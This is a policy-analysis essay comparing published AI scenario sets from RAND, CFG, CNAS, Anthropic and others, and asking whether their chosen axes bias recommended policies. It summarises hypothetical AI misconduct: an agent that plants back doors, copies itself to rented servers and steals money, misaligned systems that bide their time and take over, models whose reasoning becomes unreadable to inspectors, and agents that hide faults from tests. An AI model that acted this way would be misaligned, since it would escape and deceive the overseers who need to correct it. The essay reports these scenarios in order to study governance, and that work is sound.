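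Software can also generate scenarios without fixing their number in advance. The program by Abdelwahed and colleagues keeps one scenario for every distinct outcome it can reach within a limited number of events. In a test with six countries, any of 15 pairs could go to war, which gives 32,768 possible combinations of wars. Starting from January 2021 and allowing at most five events, the program produced eight scenarios. Each of the three wars that broke out among those countries over the next five years appeared at the end of one of these scenarios. In a similar test on the Suez Canal, the scenarios included the 2021 blockage and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but not the production stoppages of January 2024.

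Choosing scenarios to be as different as possible makes it harder to learn what a particular axis does. Suppose GO-Science added a version of Take-Off with the same scores on every axis except security, where it scored 4. The differences between the two stories across all six axes would add up to only 3 points. In the published set, the closest two stories, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, are 8 points apart, and the most distant, Slow Burn and Take-Off, are 17 apart. A method that maximises distance would probably reject the new story as a near-duplicate. But it would be the best story to compare with Take-Off, because any difference between the two futures would have to come from security.

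*Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches* (Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues, 2016) addresses this problem by looking for futures that expose a proposed policy's weaknesses, as well as for diverse ones. For a ban on open models, this method would favour adding a world where open AI is safe, or one where closed AI is dangerous. For a treaty on safety standards, it would favour one where every country complies and the AI still can't be controlled.

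## Scenario sets that vary who controls advanced AI

Business scenarios mostly leave the concentration of control over AI to the details of their stories. Writers on geopolitics tend to build their scenarios around it, because they want to know which countries AI will make stronger and so have to specify who has it. Think tanks in the United States, Canada and Europe have published sets that vary how many countries or companies control the most capable AI, and the UK's scenarios have an axis for access to it. Published scenarios therefore do not routinely omit concentration.

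The authors mean different things by "control" of advanced AI, and most of their scales have no clear place for a small group that seizes power inside a leading company or government.

### RAND's eight futures

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025), crosses two axes: how centralised AGI development is, and who gains power as a result. The second axis has four positions instead of two.

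| | AGI empowers the United States | AGI empowers US adversaries | AGI disempowers both | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In The New '90s, American companies build AGI in close partnership with the US government, which takes direct control of development because AI is better at finding security holes than at fixing them. Foreign rivals fall more than a year behind. In Cold War 2, the United States and China each try to deny the other chips and research, fail, and end up with roughly equal AGI and many autonomous weapons. This counts as a gain for China because the United States loses its clear lead. In The Corked Bottle, an AI accident, such as serious damage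 to critical infrastructure, frightens governments into a treaty that restricts AGI and lets inspectors monitor data centres, but the United States and China both quietly evade it.

Pavel and colleagues chose high-impact futures over likely ones. They first showed experts a different set of scenarios, based on whether governments manage to govern AGI, and revised it over 26 interviews. The experts regularly said that centralisation would shape the outcome. They disliked treating that outcome as a simple American win or loss, so the second axis has four positions. The authors also liked centralisation as an axis because American policy can change it, for instance through export controls on chips. American officials can therefore try to influence centralisation as well as plan for it.

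The eight stories fill every cell of the grid, so the axes aren't tied together as some of GO-Science's are. But the second axis is the geopolitical outcome. Pavel and colleagues call centralisation a "crucial determinant" of that outcome, yet each of the four outcomes occurs both when one actor leads and when several do. A reader who knows only that one actor leads can't tell whether to expect American dominance, Chinese dominance, rule by machines or a war.

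Which of the four scenarios comes about also depends on factors outside the axes, listed under each story as its key assumptions. These include whether AI favours attackers or defenders, whether it suits authoritarian governments, whether chip controls work, and whether alignment succeeds. The New '90s and The AGI Coup both have centralised development, but alignment succeeds in the first and fails in the second. Alignment is not one of the axes, although an official trying to reach the first scenario and avoid the second would need to know at least as much about it as about centralisation.

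### Concentration of what, and among whom

The centralised end of RAND's scale covers development by one actor or a small coalition, and the decentralised end covers everything from several actors to a great many. Some of the stories fit this scale badly. RAND places Cold War 2 at the decentralised end, although AGI stays so expensive in that story that two countries have nearly all of it. The same end includes The Wild Frontier, in which even political radicals can get hold of AGI. RAND places The AGI Coup at the centralised end, although several companies race to build AGI and a few of them dominate the market.

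Two governments that control advanced AI can agree on limits and watch each other's data centres, but a government can't negotiate with thousands of separate users and would do better to strengthen its defences. An official who tests an arms control treaty against "a decentralised world" could therefore conclude that the treaty would work or that it would fail, depending on which case they imagine.

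*How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), an earlier RAND set, separates companies from governments more clearly. Its four futures differ in who controls AI. In the first, American companies lead with little regulation. In the second, the US government takes over development. In the third, three Chinese organisations make a surprise breakthrough, and in the fourth, governments, companies and universities work together in an international consortium. The United States leads in the first two, so a reader can compare private with public control within one country. In the 2025 set, the relationship between industry and government is only a "related" variable, which the authors discuss where they think it particularly important.

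Competition between companies in the same country can also change a story greatly without changing which country leads. *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has one dominant American company. The group's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives that company two strong American rivals, each only a month behind. The 2026 scenario also changes what the leading company's misaligned system does when the company tries to shut it down, so readers can't attribute every difference between the two stories to competition.

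### Five scenarios with ten endings

CFG's *The future of AI* describes concentration as a scale from a single dominant actor to several competing ones. It combines this scale with the speed of AI progress and gives each of its five scenarios two endings.

| Scenario | Shared beginning | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI settles into narrow but useful tools | *A bright winter*: cheap tools spread and people have time to adapt | *Decentralised mayhem*: outsiders strip the safeguards from an open model and hacking surges |
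| Big AI | Five American companies dominate | *The agent economy*: European and open alternatives compete | *Silicon blackmail*: the companies threaten to leave Europe |
| Diplomacy | An AI agent escapes and governments start to cooperate | *Licensed utopia*: researchers make alignment work and a treaty licenses developers | *Unstable pause*: alignment lags and distrust returns |
| Arms race | The United States and China run secret projects | *Hot war*: fighting over Taiwan | *Multipolar world*: a nuclear standoff ends in a fragile truce |
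| Take-off | AI automates its own development | *The cognitive revolution*: AI runs most things, and people prosper | *Loss of control*: AI systems take over |

Big AI is the set's main story about concentrated power, but it has no single dominant actor. Three companies are roughly level, and two more are close behind. In one ending, *Silicon blackmail*, rumours spread that the five have quietly divided up the world market. Two of them suspend their European operations, and the other three use the threat of following to lobby against European regulation. In another ending, *The agent economy*, one American company also leaves Europe, but its departure does much less harm because a European developer has trained a competitive model on a new European cluster. The endings differ in whether customers have an alternative supplier, which a count of companies wouldn't show.

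Both endings start from the same events, which makes them unusually easy to compare, but a method for maximising diversity would probably reject stories this similar.

To build the set, CFG began with 25 factors, kept nine, and turned each into a yes-or-no question, which gives 512 combinations. Three of the nine concern concentration: whether a single developer is at least a year ahead of its competitors, whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and whether anyone can download a very powerful model. These questions are much clearer than a single scale from centralised to decentralised, and an official could use them to tell which scenario the world is moving towards.

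CFG then removed some combinations, which narrowed what its stories cover about concentration. It judged that, without an international agreement, one developer couldn't be a year ahead of everyone else while America's lead over China was narrow. That is correct if the leading developer is American. If it were Chinese, the American developer would be behind, and so less than a year ahead, which makes the combination possible. None of CFG's ten endings gives China a commanding lead, whereas RAND's Authoritarian Advantage scenario does.

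CFG also says it left out a future with powerful open models but no large-scale misuse, because misuse is more relevant to policy and it wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. It states that it does not consider this future unlikely. As with the UK scenarios, a minister who used the set to test a ban on powerful open models would struggle to find a future in which the ban was unnecessary.

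### A seizure of power from inside

Suppose the chief executive of a leading AI company and a few engineers secretly train its best model to obey them instead of the company or the law, then use it to take over the government. A scale that counts countries or companies would show no change, because the same country still has the best AI and the same company still built it. But control has passed from an organisation with a board, regulators and thousands of employees to perhaps five people.

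The stories differ a good deal in how much they say about each level of control.

| Story | Countries with the leading AI | Companies or projects | People who control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New '90s | One | Many companies, under US government control | Not stated |
| Cold War 2 | Two | Large companies and states | Not stated |
| *Silicon blackmail* | One | Five companies | Company leaders |
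| Arms race | Two | One national project in each country | About 200 people know of the American project |

RAND's second axis measures national power, so an insider takeover in which a president used AGI to cancel elections would still fit under "empowers the United States" as long as the country grew stronger. In The New '90s, companies and policymakers find arrangements that keep the technology from weakening the US government. These protect the government from AI companies, but the story includes no safeguards for citizens against government abuse of AGI. Some of the experts Pavel and colleagues interviewed worried that concentrated power could threaten democracy, but the scenario named The AGI Coup describes a takeover by AI systems, not by people.

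CFG comes closer to depicting an insider takeover. Besides the American project that only about 200 people know of, it has a president who worries about how much power is building up inside the leading company. In Diplomacy, an audit finds that an AI system that the US military is testing keeps recommending strategies that favour its developer. These could all be early steps, but none of the ten endings contains a takeover. CFG's advisers included Tom Davidson, who co-wrote a 2025 study of how people could use AI to seize power, so ignorance of the risk probably doesn't explain the gap.

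*AI National Security Scenarios* deals with the problem more directly. In it, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation and Canada's Privy Council Office held in March 2025 for about 30 officials, researchers and people from industry. They want safeguards against a chief executive's faction inside a company, a political or military faction inside a country, and a single country in the world. Their axis for actors runs from many developers, through one in each of two countries, to a single company or country with an unassailable lead, so it doesn't separate these levels. But their Hyperpower scenario has a single controllable superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and they name global tyranny as its main risk. A reader could easily put a small faction in charge of that superintelligence.

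The levels need separating because one policy can push them in opposite directions. If the US government merged its leading AI companies into a single secret project, it might stay further ahead of China, but it would also reduce the number of people whose cooperation a would-be dictator needed. Better security has a similar drawback, since Cass-Beggs and da Mota list protection against model theft among the things that help a leader pull away from competitors. An official who tested either policy on a single scale would learn only that it makes the world more centralised, not whether the bigger danger is abroad or at home.

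### When the ends of an axis are countries

In both The New '90s and *Silicon blackmail*, Americans have the best AI and decide who else may use it. RAND classes the first as a gain for the United States, while CFG, which writes for European policymakers, presents the second as a crisis in which Brussels scrambles to keep essential digital services running. An axis defined by which country gains therefore builds one country's judgement into the scenarios, and officials elsewhere can't use it without reinterpreting the results for their own countries.

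The grid also leaves little room for shared gains. Pavel and colleagues considered a fifth result, in which AGI strengthens the United States and its adversaries equally at the expense of everyone else, but merged it into the two in which one side gains, reasoning that such gains usually favour one side. Even if that is true, an American negotiator choosing between a joint project and a race would find no cell in which a joint project works well for both.

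*2028* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, has only two scenarios. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China wins much of the world market with cheap systems that are good enough. Which future comes about depends mainly on whether American policymakers tighten export controls and stop Chinese companies from copying American models, so the axis is largely a policy choice. Neither scenario shows the policy failing, or working while something else goes badly wrong.

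Anthropic gives serious reasons for this choice. It argues that governments have always needed people to carry out repression, and that AI could remove that limit. It also argues that a close race would pressure companies to release models without proper safety checks. A longer lead could give developers time for alignment work, but they could also use it to make their models more capable. To compare these two uses of the time, an official would need at least two scenarios in which America leads.

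In the favourable scenario, a small number of companies lead the field, and all of them are American. The set therefore presents concentration among a few companies as good, and Anthropic, which wrote it, is one of the companies likely to benefit. The scenario also depends on alignment going reasonably well, since AI is transforming healthcare, finance and cybersecurity. Anthropic described three cases for how hard alignment might be in 2023, but it doesn't vary them here. In the pessimistic case, a 24-month lead would only mean that America was first to build a system nobody could control.

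*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), written by Jacob Stokes and published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists. Stokes examines the choices that the United States and China would face in four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, or both have it. He uses these phases instead of crossed axes, and either country could be the one ahead. CNAS chose this approach because it thought AGI's effect on the rivalry had received too little rigorous attention, and because it could then study that effect without judging when or whether AGI will arrive.

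The phases still count only how many countries have AGI, so five competing American companies and one American dictator would both fit the phase in which one country has it. CNAS also notes that the phases could be hard to separate if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived. It doesn't equate having AGI with winning, because a country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence, and might fail to.

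An axis about national power suits officials in Washington, who are entitled to care most about American security. RAND's scenarios also include some results they would not welcome. Chip controls help the United States in The New '90s, fail in The Wild Frontier, and in Mushroom Cloud Computing add to the economic pressure that pushes China towards military action over Taiwan. This is more even-handed than a set in which stricter controls always lead to the better future, but it is still a poor test of the controls, because RAND wrote the result into each scenario.

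### Alignment as a trigger, an ending or a mechanism

In The Corked Bottle, a malfunctioning AI system prompts the treaty. CFG's Diplomacy gives a more detailed account of misalignment as a trigger. An AI agent called Nova plants back doors in its developer's systems, copies itself to rented servers, and makes about $140,000, mostly through phishing and cryptocurrency theft. The developer, the US military's cyber command and several cloud providers shut it down, and alarmed governments begin to cooperate. Such scenarios help with planning what to do after a warning, but they don't show whether the underlying problem is easy or hard, because a fixable fault and an unfixable one could produce the same accident.

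CFG's Take-off separates the difficulty of alignment from the effort put into it better than any of the UK scenarios. Its two endings share the same companies, race and hasty safety testing until early 2030. In *The cognitive revolution*, the AI systems broadly continue to act in line with human welfare. In *Loss of control*, most of them were never aligned. They wait until they control the economy, the military and digital infrastructure, then take over in 2032 and build a joint successor to pursue a compromise between their different goals. Because the developers put in the same effort in both endings, the difference has to come from luck or from how hard alignment turned out to be.

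Both endings involve little alignment effort, so comparing them suggests that careless development is a gamble but doesn't show how much a more careful company could improve the odds. The endings of Diplomacy do include serious alignment work. In *Licensed utopia*, researchers learn to detect deception and have a reliable way to prevent it six months later, whereas in *Unstable pause* the systems stop reasoning in readable text and the old methods of inspection fail. But outside researchers also lose access to the most advanced models in *Unstable pause*, so the two endings differ in more than technology.

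RAND's scenarios don't separate the effort developers put into alignment from how difficult it is. In The AGI Coup, developers are hasty and their technical safeguards also prove inadequate. Authoritarian Advantage depends on alignment too, though less obviously. Dictators have a classic problem, which is that their subordinates tell them what they want to hear. Pavel and colleagues suggest that AGI could solve it by being "inherently loyal and presumably truthful". If AGI learned to flatter its users instead, much of that advantage would disappear. They discuss alignment at length under The AGI Coup, but not under Authoritarian Advantage, where a Chinese victory partly depends on it.

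CNAS treats misalignment or loss of control as one of five mechanisms through which AGI could change the balance of power. The others are economic growth, influence over information, military capabilities and political effects. A reader can ask what misalignment would do in any of the four phases and to either country, because a mechanism isn't tied to a particular story. But the phases don't differ in how likely misalignment is. A framework about relative power could also make the worst cases look less important than they are, because the balance between the United States and China might barely change if both lost control of their AI.

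Cass-Beggs and da Mota use separate axes for AI capability, how reliably people can control AI systems, and the number of leading developers. Five paths for capability, two levels of control and three arrangements of developers make 30 combinations, from which they chose five scenarios they thought would bring out neglected risks. Two of the scenarios, Hypercompetition and Hyperpower, have controllable superintelligence and differ mainly in how many developers have it. In a third, nobody can control it. The low end of the control axis includes the possibility that a lesser intelligence can never reliably control a far greater one, so on a generous reading the axis also covers alignment difficulty.

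| Set | Alignment difficulty | Loss of control | Actor concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavel and colleagues, 2025 | Only in the stories | Only in the stories | Own axis |
| CFG | Only in the stories | Only in the stories | Own axis |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Part of the control axis | Own axis | Own axis |
| Anthropic | Silently constant | Silently constant | Compound axis |
| CNAS | Within a mechanism | A mechanism | Phases, counting countries only |

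Anthropic's axis combines the lead in model quality with how widely each side's AI spreads. In the second scenario, China's models are slightly weaker than America's, but China puts them to better use. Neither scenario pairs a long American lead in model quality with wider use of Chinese AI.

CFG comes close to giving alignment an axis. One of its nine yes-or-no factors is whether anyone knows a method that keeps AI systems pursuing their developers' goals, even when people can no longer judge the systems' work. Safeguards against misuse are a separate factor, so CFG doesn't merge the two as the UK's Security axis does. But it doesn't state an answer for each published scenario, so readers have to infer it from the story.

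CFG also discarded every combination in which this method is missing and AI speeds up AI research less than threefold, because it considered misalignment less dangerous in weaker systems. Cass-Beggs and da Mota made a similar choice. In their scenario with today's level of AI, systems become easier to control. In the next one up, people can mostly control them, and only superintelligence escapes their control. The UK's 2026 set also has no story in which AI at roughly human level is seriously misaligned. The three groups used different axes but left much the same gap, so an official who consulted all three could take their agreement as evidence that AI will stay manageable until it is superhuman.

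## Whether the choice of axes biases the recommended policies

Governments and companies read scenarios mainly to decide what to do, so a gap in a set matters most if it changes the advice they get. The argument that it does has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Authors recommend policies that do well across the scenarios in their set.
2. The scenarios differ only along the chosen axes, so they all share one answer to any question the authors left out.
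3. A different answer to at least one of those questions would change which policies do best.
4. The recommendations therefore lean towards policies that suit the shared answer.

If the premises hold, authors could choose their axes honestly, test every policy with care and still publish lopsided advice. But the premises fit some real scenario sets much better than others.

### Missing scenarios and no-regret lists

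Adding scenarios to a set can't add policies to its no-regret list. This part of the argument needs no evidence because it follows from what "no-regret" means. Suppose a policy counts as no-regret if it passes some test, such as doing more good than harm, in every scenario of a set. Let S be the set of published scenarios and T a larger set that contains all of S. Any policy that passes in every scenario of T must also pass in every scenario of S, so N(T) ⊆ N(S), where N is the no-regret list for a set.

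A policy makes the list only if it passes in every scenario, so adding scenarios can shorten the list but never lengthen it. Leaving a scenario out can therefore keep policies on the list that would have failed in it. For example, if five policies pass in all four scenarios of a set, and two of them fail in a new scenario about AI agents that falsify records, the list falls to three.

The proof requires the candidate policies and the test to stay the same, and in a real workshop they may not. A story about deceptive agents might prompt someone to suggest a new policy, such as testing agents for deception, and the list could grow. Authors with room for only four stories must also drop one to add another. If they replace a story about a recession with one about misaligned AI, any policy that failed only in the recession returns to the list.

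The proof doesn't cover every use of the label either. In their pilot on AI crises, Mengesha and colleagues give each government capability a no-regret score, the share of scenarios in which it helps without backfiring badly. A capability that passes in three of four scenarios scores 75 percent. Adding two scenarios in which it also passes raises its score to 83 percent.

Even where the proof applies, it shows only that a list of policies might be too long. All five policies might also have passed in the extra scenario. Finding out whether an omission matters requires working out how the policies would do in the missing scenarios.

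### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a government is choosing between two ways to bring AI agents into public services. Under fast rollout, departments can use agents as soon as they seem useful. Under gated rollout, each kind of agent has to pass tests before it gets more authority. The government has four scenarios, which differ in the speed of AI progress and the skill of the workforce. In all four, AI systems do what people intend. The right-hand half of the table adds versions of the same four scenarios in which alignment, or getting AI systems to do what people intend, is hard.

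| Story | Fast, alignment easy | Gated, alignment easy | Fast, alignment hard | Gated, alignment hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, few skills | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Slow progress, many skills | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast progress, few skills | 7 | 6 | −20 | 2 |
| Fast progress, many skills | 10 | 8 | −20 | 3 |

If alignment is easy, fast rollout has zero regret in all four stories, because no other policy scores higher, while gated rollout has regrets of 0, 1, 1 and 2. If alignment is hard, gated rollout has zero regret, and fast rollout has regrets of 1, 0, 22 and 23.

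The change affects every common rule for choosing between the two policies.

| Rule | Four stories, alignment easy | All eight stories |
|---|---|---|
| No regret in any story | Fast | Neither |
| Smallest maximum regret | Fast (0 against 2) | Gated (2 against 23) |
| Highest average score | Fast (6.75 against 5.75) | Gated (4.63 against −0.63) |
| Best worst-case score | Tie (4 each) | Gated (2 against −20) |

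Fast rollout drops off the no-regret list, leaving it empty, as the proof allows. Gated rollout doesn't replace it, because it wastes time and money when alignment is easy. Most insurance would also fail the no-regret test, because people regret buying it if nothing goes wrong. A government that acted only on no-regret policies would rarely spend much on safety, even if its scenarios varied alignment difficulty.

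Gated rollout would still have the smaller maximum regret if the two scores of −20 were instead any number below 1, because it scores 3 in the last story and its own worst regret is 2.

The average depends more on the scores, and also on how likely hard alignment is. Fast rollout is ahead by 1 point on average if alignment is easy and behind by 11.5 if it is hard, so it has the better expected score only if the chance of hard alignment is below 8 percent. If the disasters scored −2 instead of −20, the threshold would be about 29 percent. Averaging all eight stories equally assumes a 50 percent chance of hard alignment, and using only the original four assumes no chance, but nobody estimated either figure. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their own work, where "library composition becomes the implicit weighting" if nobody assigns weights to the scenarios.

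The example also assumes that the gates work. Suppose the agents can hide their faults from the tests, and gated rollout scores −20 in the last two stories as well. The maximum regret of fast rollout then drops to 1 while that of gated rollout stays at 2, so fast rollout wins again. That would be a poor reason to choose fast rollout, and it would be better to look for a third policy, such as keeping the agents out of public services.

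Adding an extreme scenario can also bias the result, so an alignment axis that included only its worst end would replace one bias with another. Maximum regret ignores probability, so one terrible story can outweigh any number of ordinary ones. Anyone who wants tighter restrictions can write a story terrible enough to justify them, and opponents of restriction can do the same for their side. For example, they could add a ninth story in which a pandemic arrives and only a health service already full of AI agents can contain it. If fast rollout scores 10 there and gated rollout scores −20, gated rollout has a maximum regret of 30, and fast rollout wins because its maximum regret is 23.

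### What five publishers recommend

The published recommendations show how well the argument fits real scenario sets. *The closing window for AI governance*, a companion piece to the scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), calls for three improvements to how governments work. The other sets' recommendations appear in the scenario reports.

| Set | Recommendations | Alignment and loss of control in the scenarios | Alignment and loss of control in the recommendations |
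|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, jobs | Nine "no-regret" strategies for businesses, including small experiments, agentic workflows, better data and planning for talent | Loss of control in the stories, on a generous reading | "Ethical guardrails", in general terms |
| GO-Science, 2023 | Three "low regret" areas: reducing bias, spreading AI skills, international collaboration | Part of the safety axis | Not named |
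| Pavel and colleagues, 2025 | Keep the US lead in AI, build alliances, develop safety and alignment protocols | Only in the stories | Named directly |
| CFG | Technical expertise in government, faster policymaking, better foresight | Only in the stories | Not named |
| CNAS | Nine steps for the United States, including talks with China, tracking AI capabilities and preparing to steal AGI technology | One of five mechanisms | Not named in any of the nine |

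Two of the five scenario sets don't fit the idea that the choice of axes drives the advice. GO-Science had a safety axis in 2023, but none of its low-regret areas is about making AI systems controllable. Pavel and colleagues suggest that safety and alignment protocols may be necessary whichever geopolitical path the world takes, even though they had no alignment axis.

The British case is somewhat ambiguous. The 2023 safety axis also covered social values, so reducing bias is partly a safety measure, and GO-Science wanted better skills partly so that people would use AI safely. Elsewhere in its findings, GO-Science called for new ways of evaluating general-purpose AI and listed ineffective safety systems among the causes of harm that policymakers should address, but it included neither evaluation nor safety systems on the low-regret list.

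The safety axis may have helped to keep expensive safety programmes off the list of low-regret areas. Three of the five scenarios scored 4 or 5 for safety, and such a programme would have looked less useful in those scenarios, much as gated rollout does when alignment is easy. GO-Science doesn't give this as a reason, but it treated other divisive questions similarly, listing how open AI should be, how fast it should develop and who should benefit as trade-offs instead of low-regret areas. This is a sensible way to use an axis, because if open models help in some scenarios and cause serious harm in others, neither banning nor promoting them can be low-regret.

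A more basic problem with the argument is that publishers rarely seem to choose policies by checking how they do in every scenario. Pavel and colleagues say they do not offer specific policy recommendations based on the scenarios' assumptions, but then conclude that keeping the US lead in AI is a foundational strategy across "multiple favorable scenarios". In Mushroom Cloud Computing, one of their unfavourable scenarios, a growing American lead frightens China into considering military action. Extending the lead would do badly there, so it can't be a no-regret policy across their scenarios.

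The axes still influenced this recommendation, but through the definition of success rather than an omission. Defining a favourable future as one in which the United States gains made it natural to recommend that the country stay ahead.

The World Economic Forum comes closer to the process the argument describes, since it offers its nine strategies as preparation for any of the four scenarios. It calls them "potential" no-regret moves and says they draw on workshops and consultations as well as the scenarios. It doesn't report scoring them. At least one looks doubtful, because a top risk in the Stalled Progress scenario is that companies overcommit to AI and get diminishing returns. A company that had invested heavily in agentic workflows might well regret it in that scenario.

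CFG bases its call for faster policymaking on the rapid change it sees across its scenarios. Yet in *A bright winter*, one of its ten endings, AI improves slowly enough for most people to adapt, and taking three years to pass a law would do much less damage. CNAS ties some of its advice to particular phases of competition. For example, it recommends preparing to steal AGI technology as a contingency plan for the phase in which only China has it.

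The premise that scenarios differ only along their axes is also weak, because writers put other differences into the stories. Writers also sometimes draw lessons that none of the stories illustrate. For example, CFG warns that people could engineer AI workforces for "singular loyalty", which might make coups possible even in established democracies, but none of its ten endings includes such a coup.

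When a factor appears in one scenario but isn't an axis, responses to it can be left out of the general recommendations. For its Age of Displacement scenario, the World Economic Forum advises companies to keep people in roles that preserve control over critical processes, and to avoid depending on a single AI provider. These are good responses to loss of control and concentrated power, but neither is among the nine strategies the Forum recommends for all four scenarios. Using two suppliers would probably protect companies at little cost in most of them.

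The Forum's no-regret list is more cautious than its slogan "Start small, build fast, scale what works" might suggest. Under that heading, it tells companies to run small, controlled experiments on low-risk problems and to expand carefully. This would catch an agent that makes obvious mistakes from the start, but it would be much less useful against one that behaves well in small trials and misbehaves only once it has access to payments or suppliers. The advice is therefore safe only if agents are sufficiently aligned, and the Forum's scenarios don't vary alignment.

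The argument is stronger as a warning to people who use a scenario set to test their own policies. If officials facing a real decision compare fast and gated rollout against four scenarios in which AI always obeys, they are doing what the first premise describes. They will get the result in the left-hand half of the invented table, whatever the publisher recommends.

### Remit, audience and funding

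The intended readers explain most of these recommendations more simply than the axes do, because publishers give their readers advice they can act on. The World Economic Forum consulted chief strategy officers about both the scenarios and the strategies, which would explain why both concentrate on workers, technology and supply chains. If the Forum had added an alignment axis but kept the same readers, it might have published a similar list with one more recommendation, about testing agents.

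CNAS focused on rivalry between the United States and China, so most of its advice is about how Washington should compete and negotiate. None of its nine headline recommendations is about making AI systems easier to align. Its analysis did cover misalignment, so a missing axis can't fully explain that omission.

CFG writes for European policymakers, whose region imports most of its advanced AI. It therefore has good reason to recommend expertise and faster lawmaking ahead of alignment research in American companies, which European governments mostly can't control. GO-Science published its 2023 findings as a continuation of an earlier paper on frontier AI risks, and may have left some of the safety advice to that paper.

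There is less evidence about funders. RAND paid for the study by Pavel and colleagues with gifts from its supporters and income from its operations, and nothing in the report suggests that donors influenced the axes. The authors warn of a more ordinary source of bias. They interviewed mainly AI experts, so the scenarios may share those experts' technical focus and blind spots. Anthropic has a more obvious interest in its two scenarios for 2028, because it would benefit from the export controls it favours. That interest doesn't show that its advice is wrong, or that it would have given different advice with another axis.

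The effect of the axes is hard to separate from that of audience and remit, which can shape both the axes and the advice. If strategy officers care about skills, a publisher writing for them may choose a skills axis and recommend training without the axis causing the recommendation. Comparing five publishers with different readers can't isolate the effect of the axes. To measure it, a researcher could give similar groups of officials two versions of the same scenario set, one with an alignment axis and one without, and compare the policies they choose.

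### Fifteen disasters, twelve of them terrorist attacks

Twelve of America's 15 national planning scenarios were terrorist attacks, which Mengesha and colleagues say skewed the government's list of capabilities. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the process in *Homeland Security* (2005). Its findings suggest that the skew was smaller than the count implies.

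The White House's Homeland Security Council wrote the scenarios after the attacks of September 2001. Twelve of the 15 scenarios were attacks, including ones with a nuclear device, nerve gas and contaminated food. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security then listed the tasks that each scenario would require, removed duplicates to leave over 1,600, picked about 300 critical ones, and grouped these into 36 capabilities.

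GAO found that 30 of the 36 capabilities applied to all hazards. Search and rescue, mass care and firefighting are useful after a bombing or an earthquake. The other six were specific to terrorism, and five of those were about prevention, such as analysing intelligence, which can't stop a natural disaster. The department's own analysis found that emergency workers would have to perform about 80 percent of the tasks in any scenario.

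However, GAO counted only what was on the list, so its percentages of the 36 can't show what was missing. The department included a task if even one scenario required it, so adding a scenario could only lengthen the list. Leaving out a flood scenario could therefore have left out a capability that only floods require. By contrast, adding a scenario can only shorten a no-regret list.

The Homeland Security Council excluded floods, industrial accidents and other common disasters because it judged that emergency services already had well-tested responses, or that another scenario would call for the same capabilities. Leaving a scenario off this kind of list does no harm if the capabilities it requires already exist or are covered by another scenario. However, the council may not have applied this test well, since some state and local officials told GAO that the scenarios did not seem to reflect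 the real risks.

The labels may have introduced a subtler bias. The department described protecting critical infrastructure as a capability against terrorist attacks. GAO pointed out that it included ordinary precautions such as shatterproof glass, which protects people in a storm as well as in a bombing. A town that took the label literally might have overlooked protection it needed against floods.

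Most federal grants for emergency workers concentrated on terrorism. GAO traced this to instructions from Congress and in a presidential directive that the department give terrorism special emphasis. The money would probably have gone the same way even if eight of the scenarios had been natural disasters. Fear of another attack influenced both the scenarios and the budget. A publisher's audience can similarly influence both the axes it chooses and the policies it recommends.

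Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, weeks after GAO finished its report. The emergency response was poor, although a major hurricane was one of the 15 scenarios. A law Congress passed the next year lets the government develop scenarios that reflect the relative risk of all hazards, including natural disasters. Better scenarios may help, but governments can still fail at something they have planned for, as they did in New Orleans.

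British pandemic planning is a closer parallel to the problem with AI scenarios. According to Mengesha and colleagues, an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but preparations did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. The planners included a pandemic but missed the feature that mattered most for the response. Similarly, an AI scenario set can include very capable agents without varying whether those agents obey.

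The same researchers' AI pilot gives some direct evidence that including severe scenarios adds to the list. The existential scenarios required only one kind of capability that the catastrophic ones did not: powers to contain AI by acting on computing power, models, deployments or infrastructure.

On the other hand, the ranking of capabilities hardly changed under most of the decision rules the team tried. International joint action and the ability to mobilise institutions ranked near the top almost every time. The exception was a rule that counted only capabilities decisive enough to stop a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions passed in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing deployed AI systems passed in 32 percent, the highest share of any capability. These results cover 13 of 65 capabilities, which the researchers rated themselves, so they are better as an illustration than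 as evidence about what governments need. A direct test of the argument would also require changing the axes, whereas these results come from changing the decision rule.

### How scenarios change experts' minds

Scenarios could influence policy even if no publisher made a recommendation, because people may come to favour policies that do well in the scenarios they read. The evidence on this is sparse. In 2016, three researchers from a long-running transport project wrote in MIT Sloan Management Review that evidence on how scenario planning affects executives' judgement was "almost nonexistent", and that the few existing experiments had conflicting results.

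The project had already produced some of the best evidence available. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports three field experiments with practitioners judging investments in their own field. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) explains the design. Two to six days before a workshop, before seeing any scenarios, each participant judged whether to invest in various pieces of transport infrastructure. The workshops used four scenarios that the participating companies and agencies intended to use in their real planning. The researchers compared these judgements with ones made after participants had worked with a scenario, to see what had changed.

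The experts judged an investment more favourably after using a scenario in which it was useful, and less favourably after using one in which it wasn't. Using several scenarios did not make them more or less confident overall, which contradicted earlier findings.

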